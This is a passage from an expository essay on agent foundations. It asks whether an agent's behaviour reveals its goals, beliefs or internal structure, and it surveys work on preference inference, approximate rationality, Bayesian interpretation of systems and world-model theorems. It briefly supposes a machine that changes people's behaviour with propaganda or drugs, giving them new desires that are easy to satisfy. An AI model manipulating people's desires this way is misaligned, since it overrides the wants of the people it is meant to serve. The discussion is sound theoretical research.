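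A utility model can have low distortion in the new situations and still mispredict almost every step an agent takes. Suppose we put the food back in the top right corner, wall off the third cell of the bottom row, and use the same utility model to predict the rule-driven forager. The model and the rule disagree in only one of the 24 open cells, the one just left of the wall, where the model predicts a step up and the rule pushes the forager right, into the wall. Averaged over the open cells, the distortion is about 0.04. But a forager that starts in the bottom left corner reaches that cell after one step and never leaves it, so the distortion averaged over its first eight steps is 7/8.

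## Why a short description can misidentify beliefs, goals and planning

Armstrong and Mindermann (2017) argue in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* that the shortest description of a person's behaviour in terms of what they want and how they choose will probably get both wrong. Their argument applies even when an observer knows exactly what the person would do in every possible situation. If the shortest description named the person's real wants and real way of choosing, such an observer could identify the mechanism from behaviour alone.

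### Splitting a policy into a planner and a reward

Armstrong and Mindermann consider a machine that watches a person to find out what the person wants. The machine has to infer a *reward function*, R, which gives each action in each state of the world a number between −1 and 1. It also has to infer a *planner*, p, which turns a reward function into a policy and includes any biases or mistakes in how the person chooses. A planner and a reward function are *compatible* with the person's policy, π, if together they produce it:

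p(R) = π

A machine can't infer a person's reward from their behavior without also inferring how well they pursue it, because people often fail to get what they want. Someone who keeps losing at chess may be trying to win and failing, or trying to lose and succeeding.

Without assumptions about the planner, which turns a reward function into a policy, an agent's behaviour doesn't rule out any reward function. One possible planner returns the agent's policy whatever reward function it is given, so any reward function paired with it produces the same behaviour. Watching the agent for longer wouldn't help, because the argument already assumes that the observer knows the whole policy.

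The machine also has no policy that guarantees a good result for every reward function the person might have. A policy's *regret* is the best total reward that any policy could achieve minus the total that this one achieves. Suppose the possible totals under R run from −10 to 10 and the machine's policy scores 4, so its regret is 6. If the person's reward function is really −R, the same policy scores −4 and its regret is 14. The two regrets always add up to the full range, here 20, so at least one of them must be 10 or more. Armstrong and Mindermann cite a general version of this result, in which every policy has, under some reward function, a regret at least half as large as the worst possible.

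### Three short but useless pairs

An obvious remedy is to apply Occam's razor and give more weight to simpler pairs. Armstrong and Mindermann measure a pair's simplicity by the length of the shortest program that outputs it. They then show that three useless pairs are almost as short as any compatible pair can be. A programmer can build all three from the policy itself. For a forager whose policy in the bottom left corner of the grid is to step right, they look like this:

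| Planner | Reward for stepping right | Reward for other moves | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Takes the action with the highest reward | 1 | 0 | Steps right |
| Takes the action with the lowest reward | −1 | 0 | Steps right |
| Ignores the reward and follows the policy | 0 | 0 | Steps right |

In other cells, the move the policy prescribes gets the 1 or −1. The top row describes a perfectly rational forager with the 1-and-0 utility function that fits any policy. The middle row describes a perfectly irrational forager that always takes the move it values least, and the bottom row describes one that wants nothing.

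These pairs are short because very little separates a policy from a pair that produces it. Anyone who has a compatible pair can recover the policy with a brief instruction to run the planner on the reward. Anyone who has the policy can build a useless pair with a few more instructions. If K is the length of the shortest program for something, and a and b are the lengths of these instructions, then

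K(π) ≤ K(p, R) + a

K(useless pair) ≤ K(π) + b

and so

K(useless pair) ≤ K(p, R) + a + b

This holds for every compatible pair, including the one that describes the person correctly. If a is 50 bits and b is 150, a useless pair is at most 200 bits longer than the correct one, which may be millions of bits long. The exact figures depend on the programming language, and someone could design a language in which the correct pair takes one bit. Armstrong and Mindermann restrict the result to languages in which short programs can perform basic operations, such as finding the largest number in a list.

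The proof doesn't show that simplicity favours the useless pairs. The standard simplicity weighting halves a hypothesis's weight for each extra bit, so a correct pair 200 bits shorter than a useless one would count as 2²⁰⁰ times more likely. The correct pair could have an advantage like this when the agent is simple. The shortest program for the planner-driven forager's policy is probably a path search together with the food's location, and adding the 1s and 0s to that program only makes it longer.

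Armstrong and Mindermann therefore need to argue separately that for a person, the correct pair is longer than the useless ones, which they offer as a conjecture. A correct pair has to specify how strong each of the person's biases is. In one set of experiments, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for various goods, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The policy includes what people pay, but not how much of each price was a mistake. People also disagree about what counts as a mistake. When the psychologists Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky asked people which of the Allais choices were rational, they got different answers, and some people changed their minds after hearing an argument. Dividing a policy into wants and mistakes therefore seems to take information that the policy doesn't contain.

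This is plausible, but Armstrong and Mindermann call a pair correct if it matches human judgements of rationality, and those judgements may not match what happens in the brain. If a brain did compute its choices from a stored valuation, a program that copied this process might be the shortest description of the policy, and its parts would correspond to those of the brain's process. This could be so even if people disagree about what is rational.

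Simplicity can't reliably determine the sign of the reward either. Reversing both the reward and the planner in the correct pair describes a person who hates everything they actually like, but whose planner flips the sign of every reward before choosing. The two reversals cancel out, so every choice stays the same, including the biased ones, and the description grows by only a few bits. Which version is shorter may depend on notation. Engineers often describe a controller as minimising a cost function, which is mathematically the same as a planner that minimises its reward. But a machine that inferred the reversed reward and tried to help would do the opposite of what the person wanted.

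Other measures of simplicity have similar problems. Limiting only the length of the reward function favours the planner that ignores a constant reward. Limiting only the length of the planner favours planners that take the highest or lowest number. Requiring the planner and the reward to be about equally long excludes all three pairs, but someone could then divide the states of the world into two groups and use a different useless pair in each. Penalising running time doesn't exclude the planner that ignores its reward, because that planner runs about as fast as the policy.

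### Assumptions that select a pair

People constantly judge what others want and where they are going wrong, and their judgments often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. They call these *normative assumptions* because they include a view of what roughly rational behaviour is.

Machine learning researchers often assume that people make random mistakes but are more likely to choose better options. This excludes the planner that seeks the lowest reward and the one that ignores rewards. It doesn't exclude the reward function that rewards whatever the policy does, so the observer must also limit what the reward can depend on, for example by letting it depend only on the cell a forager occupies.

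If these assumptions are wrong, the observer may not find out. Someone who keeps making the same mistake will seem to want the result if the observer expects only random mistakes. The observer can often find a reward function that fits the mistake, so the behaviour may not expose the wrong assumption. Armstrong and Mindermann cite earlier work in which a machine with a wrong model of the human reward function can make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

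The assumptions also determine what counts as manipulation. Suppose a machine changes someone's behaviour with propaganda or drugs. The person may be rationally pursuing new desires, or may have the same desires as before but be unable to act on them. Both accounts fit everything the person does. Armstrong and Mindermann show that a machine that gives the new-desires account even a small probability may change people's behaviour, because it can give them new desires that are very easy to satisfy.

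One can also make assumptions about the agent's internal structure. In one of Armstrong and Mindermann's examples, Alice is playing poker against Bob and has a full house, which only one of his 990 possible hands would beat. Bob has been playing very confidently, and Alice calls his bet. She may want money and expect to win because of her cards, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and expect him to win because he seems confident.

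Armstrong and Mindermann write a short program for each possibility. The money-seeking program estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if the chance is above one half. The flattering program estimates that chance from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call, but anyone who read the code would know whether Alice wanted to win money or flatter Bob.

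This works only if the variable labelled as the chance of winning represents that chance, and the variables in a brain aren't labelled. An observer could also watch Alice in other games, such as one where she knows Bob's cards. But Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people who judge each other from behaviour in this way already rely on many normative assumptions.

### One diner with two possible sets of preferences

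It can be hard to decide which label applies to which part of an agent, even when everyone accepts the same formal model. In *The Parts of an Imperfect Agent*, Aronowitz discusses theories of approximate rationality, which describe how, and how far, real agents fall short of ideal standards. She argues that almost every such theory has a rival that fits the same evidence but divides the agent into significantly different parts.

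In her main example, a diner slightly prefers eggplant to Xi'an noodles. The diner then notices that the menu also includes Lanzhou noodles, which they have always found less tasty than Xi'an noodles, and chooses the Xi'an noodles. Experiments have found many such shifts, which seem to violate the *independence of irrelevant alternatives*, the principle that if an agent prefers A to B when those are the only options, adding more options can't make it prefer B to A.

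Andrew Howes and colleagues explain such shifts with a model in which people know the values of their options only through noisy samples, so comparing options gives them extra information. Suppose the diner estimates the eggplant at 6 out of 10 but thinks the Xi'an noodles could be anywhere from 0 to 10, with an average of 5. If the diner then judges the Xi'an noodles better than another dish drawn from the same range, their expected value rises above the eggplant's to about 6.7, the average for the better of two random draws.

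Aronowitz gives this model two readings. On the *structural* reading, the diner's preferences are underlying values that the diner can't observe clearly when deciding. On the *dispositional* reading, which she adapts from the philosopher Thomas Icard, the preferences are the diner's tendency to produce some samples rather than others, and the diner need not store any values. Similarly, balls that fall through the pegs of a Galton box pile up in a bell curve, although nothing in the box represents one.

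| | Structural reading | Dispositional reading |
|---|---|---|
| Preferences satisfy the independence principle | Yes | No, or the principle doesn't apply |
| The diner chooses as well as the available information allows | Yes | No |
| Choices always reflect preferences | No | Yes |

The structural and dispositional readings use the same equations and predict the same orders, but they differ on what the diner wants. On the structural reading, a friend who orders for the diner should try to work out the hidden values, whereas on the dispositional reading, the diner's preferences themselves may depend on the menu.

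Aronowitz argues that decision theory can't settle the disagreement because its ideal agent has no particular inner workings. Coherence arguments for its axioms, for example, concern what an agent does, regardless of how it decides. Researchers also shouldn't simply choose the reading that makes people look more rational, because how rational people are is one of the things they are trying to find out.

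Simplicity helps to choose between the structural and dispositional readings only in extreme cases. It favours the structural reading if the diner's orders are almost perfectly consistent, because an elaborate sampling process would be an unnecessary complication. It favours the dispositional reading if the orders are very erratic, because hidden values would explain little about them. Aronowitz thinks that people are probably somewhere in between.

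Evidence from the brain could help more, but mainly by supporting the structural reading. Aronowitz accepts that the dispositional reading would be needlessly complicated if neuroscientists found a tidy ranking of outcomes in the brain. Failing to find one wouldn't refute the structural reading, because decision theory includes no account of what a stored preference should look like in neurons. Her claim that no evidence can distinguish the rival readings is a little too strong in this case, because researchers would have good evidence for the structural reading if they found stored values, changed them and saw the diner's orders change to match.

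Aronowitz finds similar disputes about memory and changing desires. Remembering an event could mean retrieving a stored trace or reconstructing the event, and people whose wants change over the years could be changing their values or discovering what they wanted all along. Sometimes one reading is clearly better. If a model describes a scientist as sampling from the space of possible theories, the scientist's head is still unlikely to contain the whole space. When both readings remain plausible, Aronowitz thinks choosing between them will require new standards for imperfect agents, such as standards of efficiency and partial coherence.

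### A utility function written in weights and activations

A short description can have the form of a utility function without mentioning anything the agent might want. A commenter on the forum LessWrong argues this to dispute the idea that a system counts as an agent if a simple enough utility function describes it. The comment responds to *Consequentialists*, a post about physical structures that steadily accumulate influence over the world.

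The commenter's example is a transformer, the type of neural network behind most language models. It represents text as lists of numbers called activations. Each layer computes new activations from earlier ones using weights, which are numbers set during training. The commenter thinks one could probably find a fairly concise *energy function* for the network, which is lowest when the activations are the ones the network actually computes.

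It is easy to write down a simple version. If one unit of a network doubles its input, its energy could be

E = (output − 2 × input)²

With an input of 3, the energy is 0 if the output is 6 and positive for any other output. Adding up similar terms for every unit gives an energy function E for the whole network, and the network always maximises the utility function −E.

This energy function is about as complex as the network, because it contains all the weights. It predicts every output but refers only to weights and activations. Suppose the network is writing dialogue for a character who is scheming to become mayor. The energy is 0 whenever the network does its arithmetic correctly, whatever the character wants, so the function doesn't reveal the character's goal or how far the character would go to achieve it.

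Requiring a utility function to be much shorter than the agent's whole policy may not be enough to make it meaningful. The commenter expects that approximate energy functions could also be shorter than the policy while revealing little about long-run behaviour, but doesn't construct one. Even as a conjecture, this shows that inferring goals from a short description requires another premise, about the terms in which the description is written.

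The post's author largely accepts the point and suspects that it also applies to people. A tidy theory in unfamiliar mathematics might predict everything a brain makes the body do. The author thinks of people as accumulating money, prestige and other social resources because those are the concepts available, and would probably switch to the unfamiliar theory if it predicted better and was practical to use. This is a sensible defence of predicting people, or a powerful AI, by the resources they gather. It doesn't defend the idea that the shortest description reveals an agent's goals, since the author prefers the familiar concepts because they are usable.

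### Reading beliefs from internal states

An observer who can't identify an agent's parts from a short description might hope to find them by looking inside. In *Interpreting Dynamical Systems as Bayesian Reasoners*, Virgo, Biehl and McGregor (2021) consider what an observer could establish about a machine's beliefs by seeing all its internal states and knowing how each input changes them.

The observer has to choose a model of how the outside world produces the machine's inputs and an *interpretation map*, which assigns a belief to each internal state. The interpretation is *consistent* if, whenever an input moves the machine from one state to another, the belief assigned to the new state is the old belief updated on that input by Bayes' rule.

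One of their machines receives inputs of +1 and −1 and stores a single number, k, which is how many more +1s than −1s it has received. An observer can interpret it as trying to work out which of two coins is producing the inputs. One coin gives +1 three quarters of the time, and the other gives +1 a quarter of the time. Each +1 multiplies the odds in favour of the three-quarters coin by 0.75/0.25, or 3, and each −1 divides them by 3. If the machine starts out undecided, its belief that it has this coin is

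P = 1 / (1 + 3⁻ᵏ)

This is 0.5 when k is 0, 0.75 when k is 1 and 0.9 when k is 2. The machine only adds and subtracts 1, but the beliefs assigned to its states always change as Bayes' rule requires.

Infinitely many other interpretations are also consistent. If the coins give +1 with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, each +1 multiplies the odds by 9, and the belief at k = 1 is 0.9 instead of 0.75. The machine's workings give no reason to prefer either figure.

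Another machine counts the +1s and −1s separately. Virgo and colleagues interpret it as estimating the bias of a coin that could have any bias. They show that the two-coin interpretation also applies to it, because the difference between its counts changes in the same way as k. After 600 +1s and 400 −1s, the machine assigns a probability of 0.60 to the next input being +1 on the any-bias interpretation. On the two-coin interpretation, it is practically certain that it has the three-quarters coin, so it assigns 0.75. An observer who can see everything in the machine still can't tell which probability it assigns.

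Some machines allow only trivial interpretations, in which every state has the same belief. Virgo and colleagues prove this for any machine with finitely many states in which every input could take it from any state to any other. From a given state, Bayes' rule allows only one belief after each input, so if the machine could end up in any state, all the states must share that belief. An informative interpretation therefore requires some transitions to be impossible, which Virgo and colleagues call "a fairly strong constraint". McGregor and colleagues later described the conditions for a consistent interpretation as "relatively weak". Any machine that follows fixed rules and has more than one state, such as a digital computer, has impossible transitions, but this doesn't guarantee that an informative interpretation exists.

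The consistency test also has a loophole. If an observer interprets a state as being certain that some input won't occur, Bayes' rule doesn't determine what the machine should believe if the input occurs anyway, so any belief passes the test.

An agent can reason consistently and still be wrong, so comparing the attributed beliefs with the real world doesn't identify the right interpretation either. Virgo and colleagues allow that wider facts, such as what a device's designer intended or what evolution selected for, might favour one interpretation. *A "good regulator theorem" for embodied agents* (2025) states that the choice of interpretation map "belongs to the observer and not to the system itself".

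An observer can learn more if the machine also acts. *Interpreting systems as solving POMDPs* (Biehl and Virgo, 2022) extends the approach to goals, using decision problems in which an agent can't see the full state of the world. For the interpretation to hold, the machine's actions must be the best available given the beliefs and reward function that the observer attributes to it.

Suppose the machine with two counts can pay 0.70 for a ticket that returns 1 if the next input is +1. It buys the ticket after 300 +1s and 100 −1s, but not after 600 and 400. The any-bias interpretation puts the chance of another +1 at about 0.75 in the first case and 0.60 in the second, so it explains both choices if the machine wants money. The two-coin interpretation assigns the same belief in both cases, because the counts differ by 200 each time. An observer can keep that interpretation only by supposing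 that the machine doesn't care whether it buys the ticket, which again means assigning it the constant reward function.

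## When robust performance requires structure inside the agent

Very different mechanisms can produce the same behaviour, but some mechanisms are too limited to produce certain behaviours. For example, a 25-entry table can't follow the food when it moves around the grid. If an agent does well in a wide enough range of situations, perhaps only a few kinds of mechanism could be responsible, and an observer could then infer something about its internal structure. Whether such inferences hold is the agent structure problem in agent foundations, the mathematical study of what agents are.

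### Garrabrant's question and the giant look-up table

In a 2019 post, Scott Garrabrant asked whether agent-like behaviour implies agent-like architecture. He suggested that the architecture might consist of a world model, a goal, and a search for an output that the model predicts will lead to the goal. He didn't think the question was well specified, but hoped that trying to make the answer "yes" would help show what the terms should mean. Dovetail, a research group that works on the question, mentions the post in its short history, *Agent structure problem*.

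A giant look-up table is an apparent counterexample to this idea, because the five-billion-entry table behaves as the planner does without doing any search. Garrabrant replied that producing such a table may require an agent-like process, and in this case it did, because every entry came from the planner. A program that prints all possible tables isn't a counterexample either, because it may take an agent to pick out the one that behaves well. He therefore widened the claim to say that if a program behaves like an agent, there must be agent-like architecture in the program, in its causal history, or in the process that brought it to someone's attention.

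The wider claim is more plausible but less useful to someone who has only the program. Once the planner has produced the table, an engineer can't redirect the forager by changing the planner's goal.

The claim could also become empty if its terms are defined too broadly. One commenter raised the Sphex wasp, which responds to the same stimulus in the same way every time. The wasp doesn't search, but one could say that evolution did, using its ancestors' environments as a model of the world. Garrabrant wanted his definition to be general enough to include evolution. But if anything that carries information about the world is a world model, and any process that yields information about outcomes is a search, then almost anything that reliably produces a result will have both.

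### Steering the world robustly

In *Clarifying the Agent-Like Structure Problem* (2022), Wentworth conjectures that a system that steers far-away parts of the world into a small fraction of their possible states very probably contains a world model and a search process.

Thane Ruthenis, commenting on the post, suggests this might be true because a system that controls something distant has to predict what else will affect it and counteract those influences in advance. An ordinary thermostat doesn't need a model of the world, but it would need a very good one to keep a room warm while a hostile civilisation tried to cool it.

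Another commenter, Alex Flint, suggests possible counterexamples. A virus can set a whole population coughing, and a script that exploits a security flaw can take over computers across the internet, although neither has a world model. Adam Jermyn replies that these succeed only until people develop immunity or patch the flaw. Wentworth confirms that he meant to require robust steering, which would exclude such cases.

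Flint also has an objection that robustness doesn't answer. He describes an algorithm that starts with a rough plan and repeats three steps:

1. Sample many possible models of the world.
2. Score each one by how well it fits the evidence.
3. Adjust the plan slightly to do better in each model, giving more weight to models with higher scores.

Flint expects this to reach the same plan as an agent that first works out what the world is like and then plans, though generally with more computation. Yet its memory never holds a best model or a probability for each model. If he is right, good performance can't show that an agent keeps its world model separate from its planning. He thinks it would be interesting to prove that the most efficient algorithms do keep them separate.

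### A programme for a theorem

Alex Altair's *Towards a formalization of the agent structure problem* outlines the theorem that researchers would like to prove. His working hypothesis is that an agent contains a model of the world, a module that plans with it, and some record of what the agent values. The proposed procedure is to filter out policies that perform badly or have long descriptions, then ask what the remaining ones must have in common:

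1. Choose a varied class of environments and a class of policies whose internal structure is specified.
2. Run every policy in every environment for a time T.
3. Discard policies whose performance falls short of the ideal by more than some amount, d.
4. Discard policies whose descriptions are longer than some limit, L.
5. Find a lower bound on the agent structure of the policies that remain.

The desired result is a function g such that every remaining policy satisfies

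agent structure ≥ g(d, T, L)

The environments have to vary because simple rules can succeed in simple environments. In a maze without loops, for example, a policy that keeps to the left-hand wall always reaches the end. A longer running time should let agents outperform such rules. The length limit excludes look-up tables, which need a row for every sequence of observations. With two possible observations at each step, there are about a billion sequences of 30 steps. But if the limit is too strict, it will exclude the agents as well.

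This is still a research programme. Altair says it isn't even a conjecture yet, because most of its terms are undefined. In particular, nobody has supplied the definition of "agent structure" that it needs. The inequality is also trivially true if g is always zero. Altair allows that some policies might approach perfect performance with no agent structure. Dovetail would consider that result valuable too, because it would mean reliably capable AI systems could lack the structure that makes agents dangerous.

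Even a proof that robust performance requires structure inside the agent might leave the agent's values uncertain. Altair notes that an agent's policy can score well on one utility function while the agent is trying to increase a similar one.

### Why a finite machine needs loops to outdo a table

*Robust Finite Policies are Nontrivially Structured*, a post from Dovetail's research fellowship, proves a small result of this kind. In any one finite environment, some finite table performs almost as well as the best possible policy, so high performance there doesn't show that a policy has any structure. The post instead considers how performance grows as the environment gets larger.

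An initial condition is a starting state together with a goal. A policy's performance is the sum of its probabilities of success over all initial conditions. A look-up table policy lists an action for each of finitely many inputs, where an input consists of the goal and the history so far. It gives one default action for all other inputs. This puts a limit on its performance:

performance of table ≤ number of initial conditions in table + performance of default action

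Each initial condition in the table adds at most 1 to the total. For any other initial condition, the agent takes the default action at every step, because every later input still includes the same starting state and goal. The number of initial conditions in the table stays fixed as the environment grows, so the table's performance grows no faster than that of its default action.

Suppose a forager has to reach food on open square grids of every size, starting from any cell, with the food in any cell. A forager that always steps right succeeds only if the food is in its starting cell or to the right in the same row. Grids up to five cells wide allow 979 combinations of grid, start and food, and stepping right succeeds in 140 of them. A forager with a table of correct moves for all 979 would succeed every time. Grids up to 100 cells wide allow about 2.05 billion combinations, and stepping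 right succeeds in about 12.9 million. Using the same table where it applies and stepping right elsewhere adds only 839 successes, while a rule of always stepping toward the food succeeds in every combination.

Now suppose that a policy's performance grows faster than that of any default action. The rest of the proof has three steps:

1. The policy can't be a look-up table policy, so at least two actions must each be its response to infinitely many inputs. If only one action were, a finite table could list all the exceptions and use that action as the default.
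2. The post assumes that a finite automaton implements the policy. This is a machine with a fixed number of internal states that reads its input one character at a time. Each character moves it to a state, possibly the same one, and the state in which it finishes determines the action.
3. Infinitely many inputs must include some that are longer than the number of states. On these, the machine has to return to a state it has already visited, so it must contain a loop.

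The post concludes that the machine has at least two "classifying" cycles, one for each action, but these can share a loop. For example, a machine that alternates between two states, outputting "left" after an even number of characters and "right" after an odd number, has only one loop. It counts as having two cycles because its two states have different actions.

This is much less than a goal or a planner, as the post acknowledges. Suppose the first character of the input gives the direction of the food. A machine could read it, go to one of five states (one for each move and one for staying put), and remain there while it reads the rest. This implements the rule of stepping toward the food, and each of the five states loops back to itself. The machine has more than enough cycles to satisfy the theorem, but it has no map and no utilities. The theorem therefore distinguishes the rule from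 a finite table but not from the planner.

The premise is also hard to establish by observation, because it concerns an endless series of environments. For any finite set of tests, some finite lookup table would pass them all, so an observer needs a reason beyond the test results to believe that an agent's performance will keep growing.

### World models in agents that can pursue many goals

Theorems about world models give more specific results. Roger Conant and W. Ross Ashby's "good regulator theorem" (1970) supposedly shows that anything that controls a system well must be a model of it. Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, object that it shows only that, under strong assumptions, a good controller acts deterministically. A controller that always does the same thing could meet this condition.

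Their own theorem is about agents that can achieve many different goals. It assumes the following:

- **The environment** has finitely many states and at least two actions, and the agent can get from any state to any other. The probability P that a given action in one state leads to another stays fixed over time. The agent always sees which state it is in.
- **The goals** can be sequences of sub-goals or a choice between such sequences. For example, a maintenance robot might have to either repair a machine step by step or find an engineer. The depth of a goal, n, is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence.
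- **The agent** receives the goal as an input and acts deterministically. For every goal up to depth n, its probability of success is at least 1 − δ times the best possible, where δ is its maximum failure rate.

The theorem places no conditions on how the agent was built or trained, and doesn't require its preferences to satisfy any axioms. It shows that an observer can estimate every P from the policy alone.

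Suppose one cell of the grid is slippery, so stepping right from it works with probability 0.7. The observer doesn't know this probability but has a forager that acts optimally for any goal it is given. The observer tells the forager to step right from the slippery cell ten times, returning after each attempt, and to finish with either at most r successes or more than r. The two alternatives require different opening moves, so the forager's first action shows which one it is attempting. The observer repeats this test for each value of r.

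| r | Chance of at most r successes | Chance of more than r | Forager attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.15 | 0.85 | More than 5 |
| 6 | 0.35 | 0.65 | More than 6 |
| 7 | 0.62 | 0.38 | At most 7 |
| 8 | 0.85 | 0.15 | At most 8 |

The forager switches at 7, so the observer infers that 7 is the median number of successes and that P is about 0.7. A less competent forager might switch at a slightly different point. If δ is 0.4, for example, it may still attempt "more than 7", because 0.38 is more than 60% of 0.62. Repeating the procedure for every combination of state, action and next state gives a complete model of how the environment responds to the agent.

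The paper gives this limit on the error for goals with a depth greater than 1:

|estimate − P| ≤ √[2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))]

If P is 0.7 and δ is 0.1, the error is at most about 0.07 at a depth of 100 and 0.02 at a depth of 1,000. An agent that fails often can still reveal an accurate model if it meets the requirement for long enough goals. With δ at 0.9 and a depth of 1,000, the error is at most about 0.06. The probabilities of rare events are harder to recover. If P is 0.001, an agent with a δ of 0.1 and a depth of 100 could give an estimate that is off by nearly 0.005, almost five times the true probability, so it need not have learned that the event can happen.

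Richens and colleagues contrast their result with Savage's theorem. It may be possible to assign beliefs and a utility function to an agent that acts completely at random, even though acting at random requires learning nothing about the world. Their own method recovers probabilities close to the true ones, which supports the much stronger conclusion that a competent policy must contain information about the real environment.

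The conclusion doesn't extend to *myopic* agents, which pursue only immediate outcomes. Richens and colleagues prove that even a perfect myopic agent's behavior may reveal nothing about the size of any transition probability. If stepping right is the forager's best chance of reaching a cell on the next move, it should step right whether that works 90% of the time or 9%. Behavior reveals more when goals have many steps, because the agent has to compare how often outcomes will occur over repeated attempts.

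They also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a randomly generated environment with 20 states and five actions. The agents learned from records of random movement, and those trained on longer records could handle deeper goals. Every agent failed completely at some goals, so none met the theorem's requirement for any δ below 1. The procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error, which fell roughly in proportion to 1/√n as the agents mastered deeper goals. This suggests the method can work despite some complete failures if average performance is good, at least in a small environment where the agent can see everything.

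### The earlier theorem about causes

The work followed *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024), by Richens and Everitt. *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (2026) summarises the earlier result as showing that an agent that does well under a sufficiently wide range of interventions on its environment must have learned an approximate causal model of it. The 2025 theorem varies the goal instead of the environment.

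Richens and colleagues point out that adapting to new environments requires more knowledge than achieving new goals. Suppose a room's temperature and its thermometer reading always change together. An agent in that room can achieve its goals by knowing how likely each combination of temperature and reading is after each action, even if it doesn't know that the temperature causes the reading. But it needs to know this if it also has to cope when someone tampers with the thermometer.

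### Random choices, hidden states and memory

*General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) removes two of the 2025 theorem's assumptions. The agent may now choose at random, as long as its failure rate is below one half. With a failure rate of one half, it could be flipping a coin between the two alternatives every time, and its choices would tell the observer nothing. The limit on the error is also looser, because an agent can partly substitute randomness for knowledge.

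The agent also no longer needs to see what state it is in, and the result holds even if every state looks the same. The test goals require the agent to return repeatedly to one particular cell, but Cifuentes explains that they have no time limit, so an agent that wanders at random will get there eventually. Wandering is optimal for these goals after the first move. The agent only has to judge at the start which alternative is more likely to come true.

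This is possible partly because the goals refer to the real states, so an agent can achieve one without being able to tell that it has. If the goals referred only to what the agent observes, and every state looked the same, an optimal agent wouldn't need to know the transition probabilities. Cifuentes adds that the result might also fail if slow success counted for less than fast success. The theorem is correct, but an agent that meets its conditions on the test goals could still be bad at finding its way around.

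Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, uses average performance instead of requiring competence at every goal, and derives a conclusion about the agent's memory. Suppose a forager reaches a door that looks the same every time and has to bet on whether it will open. The door opens with probability 0.9 after one history and 0.1 after another, and the two histories are equally common. If both histories leave the forager's memory in the same state, it must bet in the same way after each, so it will be right only half the time on average. A forager that remembered the difference could be right 90% of the time. Doing better than half therefore requires different memory states after the two histories.

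This is a constraint on the mechanism because it concerns the agent's internal states, but it is a weak one. An agent that kept an unprocessed log of everything it had observed would satisfy it without storing any probabilities.

Nayebi also shows that simple bets don't fully reveal an agent's predictions. An optimal bet on the door shows whether the chance of its opening is above one half, but not whether it is 0.6 or 0.9. To find the probability, the observer can offer the forager a choice between betting on the door and entering a lottery with known odds, then vary the odds until the forager switches. Even perfect performance doesn't generally reveal what would have happened if the agent had acted differently on a particular occasion, because the probabilities of what follows each action don't generally determine this.

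### Partial world models

Few agents could perform well on every goal, and *World Models in Pieces* (2026) argues that in very large environments, generally none can. It shows that good performance on a smaller set of goals guarantees accurate estimates for only some transitions. *Affordances Enable Partial World Modeling with LLMs* (2026) likewise shows that if an agent can achieve a limited set of aims, its policy encodes a model of the actions relevant to them. For example, an agent that reliably reaches goals in one corner of a grid may not have a model of the rest.

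Harwood, Faustino and Altair (2026), in *Calculating Mutual Information between a Reward Maximizer and its Environment*, measure how much an observer can learn from an agent with a single goal. The observer starts out treating all possible transition probabilities as equally likely, then learns which policy is optimal for a known reward function. If the environment has n states and m actions, and the reward isn't the same in every state, the policy provides exactly

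n × log₂ m bits

of information about the environment.

Each of the 5²⁵ possible tables for the forager's grid is optimal in an equal share of the possible environments, so learning which one is optimal rules out all but 1/5²⁵ of those environments and provides about 58 bits of information. The result applies equally to a planner and to a 25-entry table because it concerns only the policy. Harwood and colleagues say they make no claim about the form a world model must take.

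### Why the theorems don't reach utilities

*General agents contain world models* uses "contain" to mean recoverable from behaviour, the weakest of the three senses in which something can be in an agent. The observer recovers the probabilities by giving the policy test goals and seeing how it acts. A table listing the right first action for every test goal would yield the same probabilities as a planner. Richens and colleagues add that a neural network's internal activity must also encode the model, because that activity determines the policy. This is true only if there is no limit on the computation an observer may use to decode it. They accept that the theorem doesn't show that the agent uses the model to plan, which would have to be checked by inspecting the agent's internals.

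The theorems also don't reveal what the agent wants, because the observer supplies the goal. Richens and colleagues describe three related problems:

| Known | To find |
|---|---|
| Environment and goal | Policy (planning) |
| Environment and policy | Goal (preference inference) |
| Policy and goal | Environment (their theorem) |

Each problem starts from two of the three items, so an observer who knows only the policy can't use the theorem to find the other two. An agent's competence at assigned goals also doesn't show why it pursues them. One robot might follow instructions because it values obedience, and another because it expects a reward. If they are equally competent, the procedure recovers an accurate world model from both but doesn't distinguish their motives.

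Among Nayebi's theorems, the one about changing circumstances comes closest to being about values. If the best bet on the same question depends on which of several regimes the agent is in, and its current observation doesn't reveal the regime, a successful agent's memory must keep track of it. Nayebi compares such memory states to emotions or bodily drives, which influence behaviour across many tasks. But a forager that remembers whether it is the dry season, because this changes where food will be, is keeping track of a fact about the world and need not represent how good the food is.

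*Action-Sufficient Goal Representations* (2026) considers only goals that an agent receives as inputs, and how far an encoding can compress a goal while still allowing the agent to calculate the value of every state. Suppose the value is 0 only when the agent is exactly at its goal. If two different goals had the same encoding, the agent would assign them the same values, so it could not assign 0 only at the correct state for each. The encoding must therefore preserve every detail of the goal, even those that never affect which actions are right. An agent that only has to choose the right actions could drop those details, so acting well can require less information about a goal than calculating values does.

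Experiments on animals offer more direct evidence about an agent's own goals. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (2026) describes *reward devaluation*, in which a rewarding outcome stops being rewarding. For example, researchers might move the water in a maze. If a rat soon stops going to the old location, they take this as evidence that it represents a goal, because a habit would persist for longer. This is reasonable evidence if habit is the only serious alternative, but a large enough lookup table would also pass the test.

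The method that recovers an agent's world model changes the agent's goal while the environment stays the same. To recover the agent's values, an observer could try the reverse and watch the same agent in different environments. Richens and colleagues cite an earlier result that fully recovering a reward function requires knowing the optimal policy in several environments. But this assumes that the agent is optimal, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that behaviour can't establish that. The agent also might not contain the recovered function. For example, the designer of Russell and Subramanian's mail sorter used a utility function to choose a program that doesn't contain one.

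## Evidence from inside brains and trained neural networks

The designer of a mail sorter can read its program to find out whether it contains a utility function. Nobody wrote the program that a brain or a trained neural network runs, so researchers have to experiment. Recording internal states can show at most that a value can be decoded from them. To show that the agent causally uses that value, researchers also have to change those states.

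### Reading the value of juice from neurons

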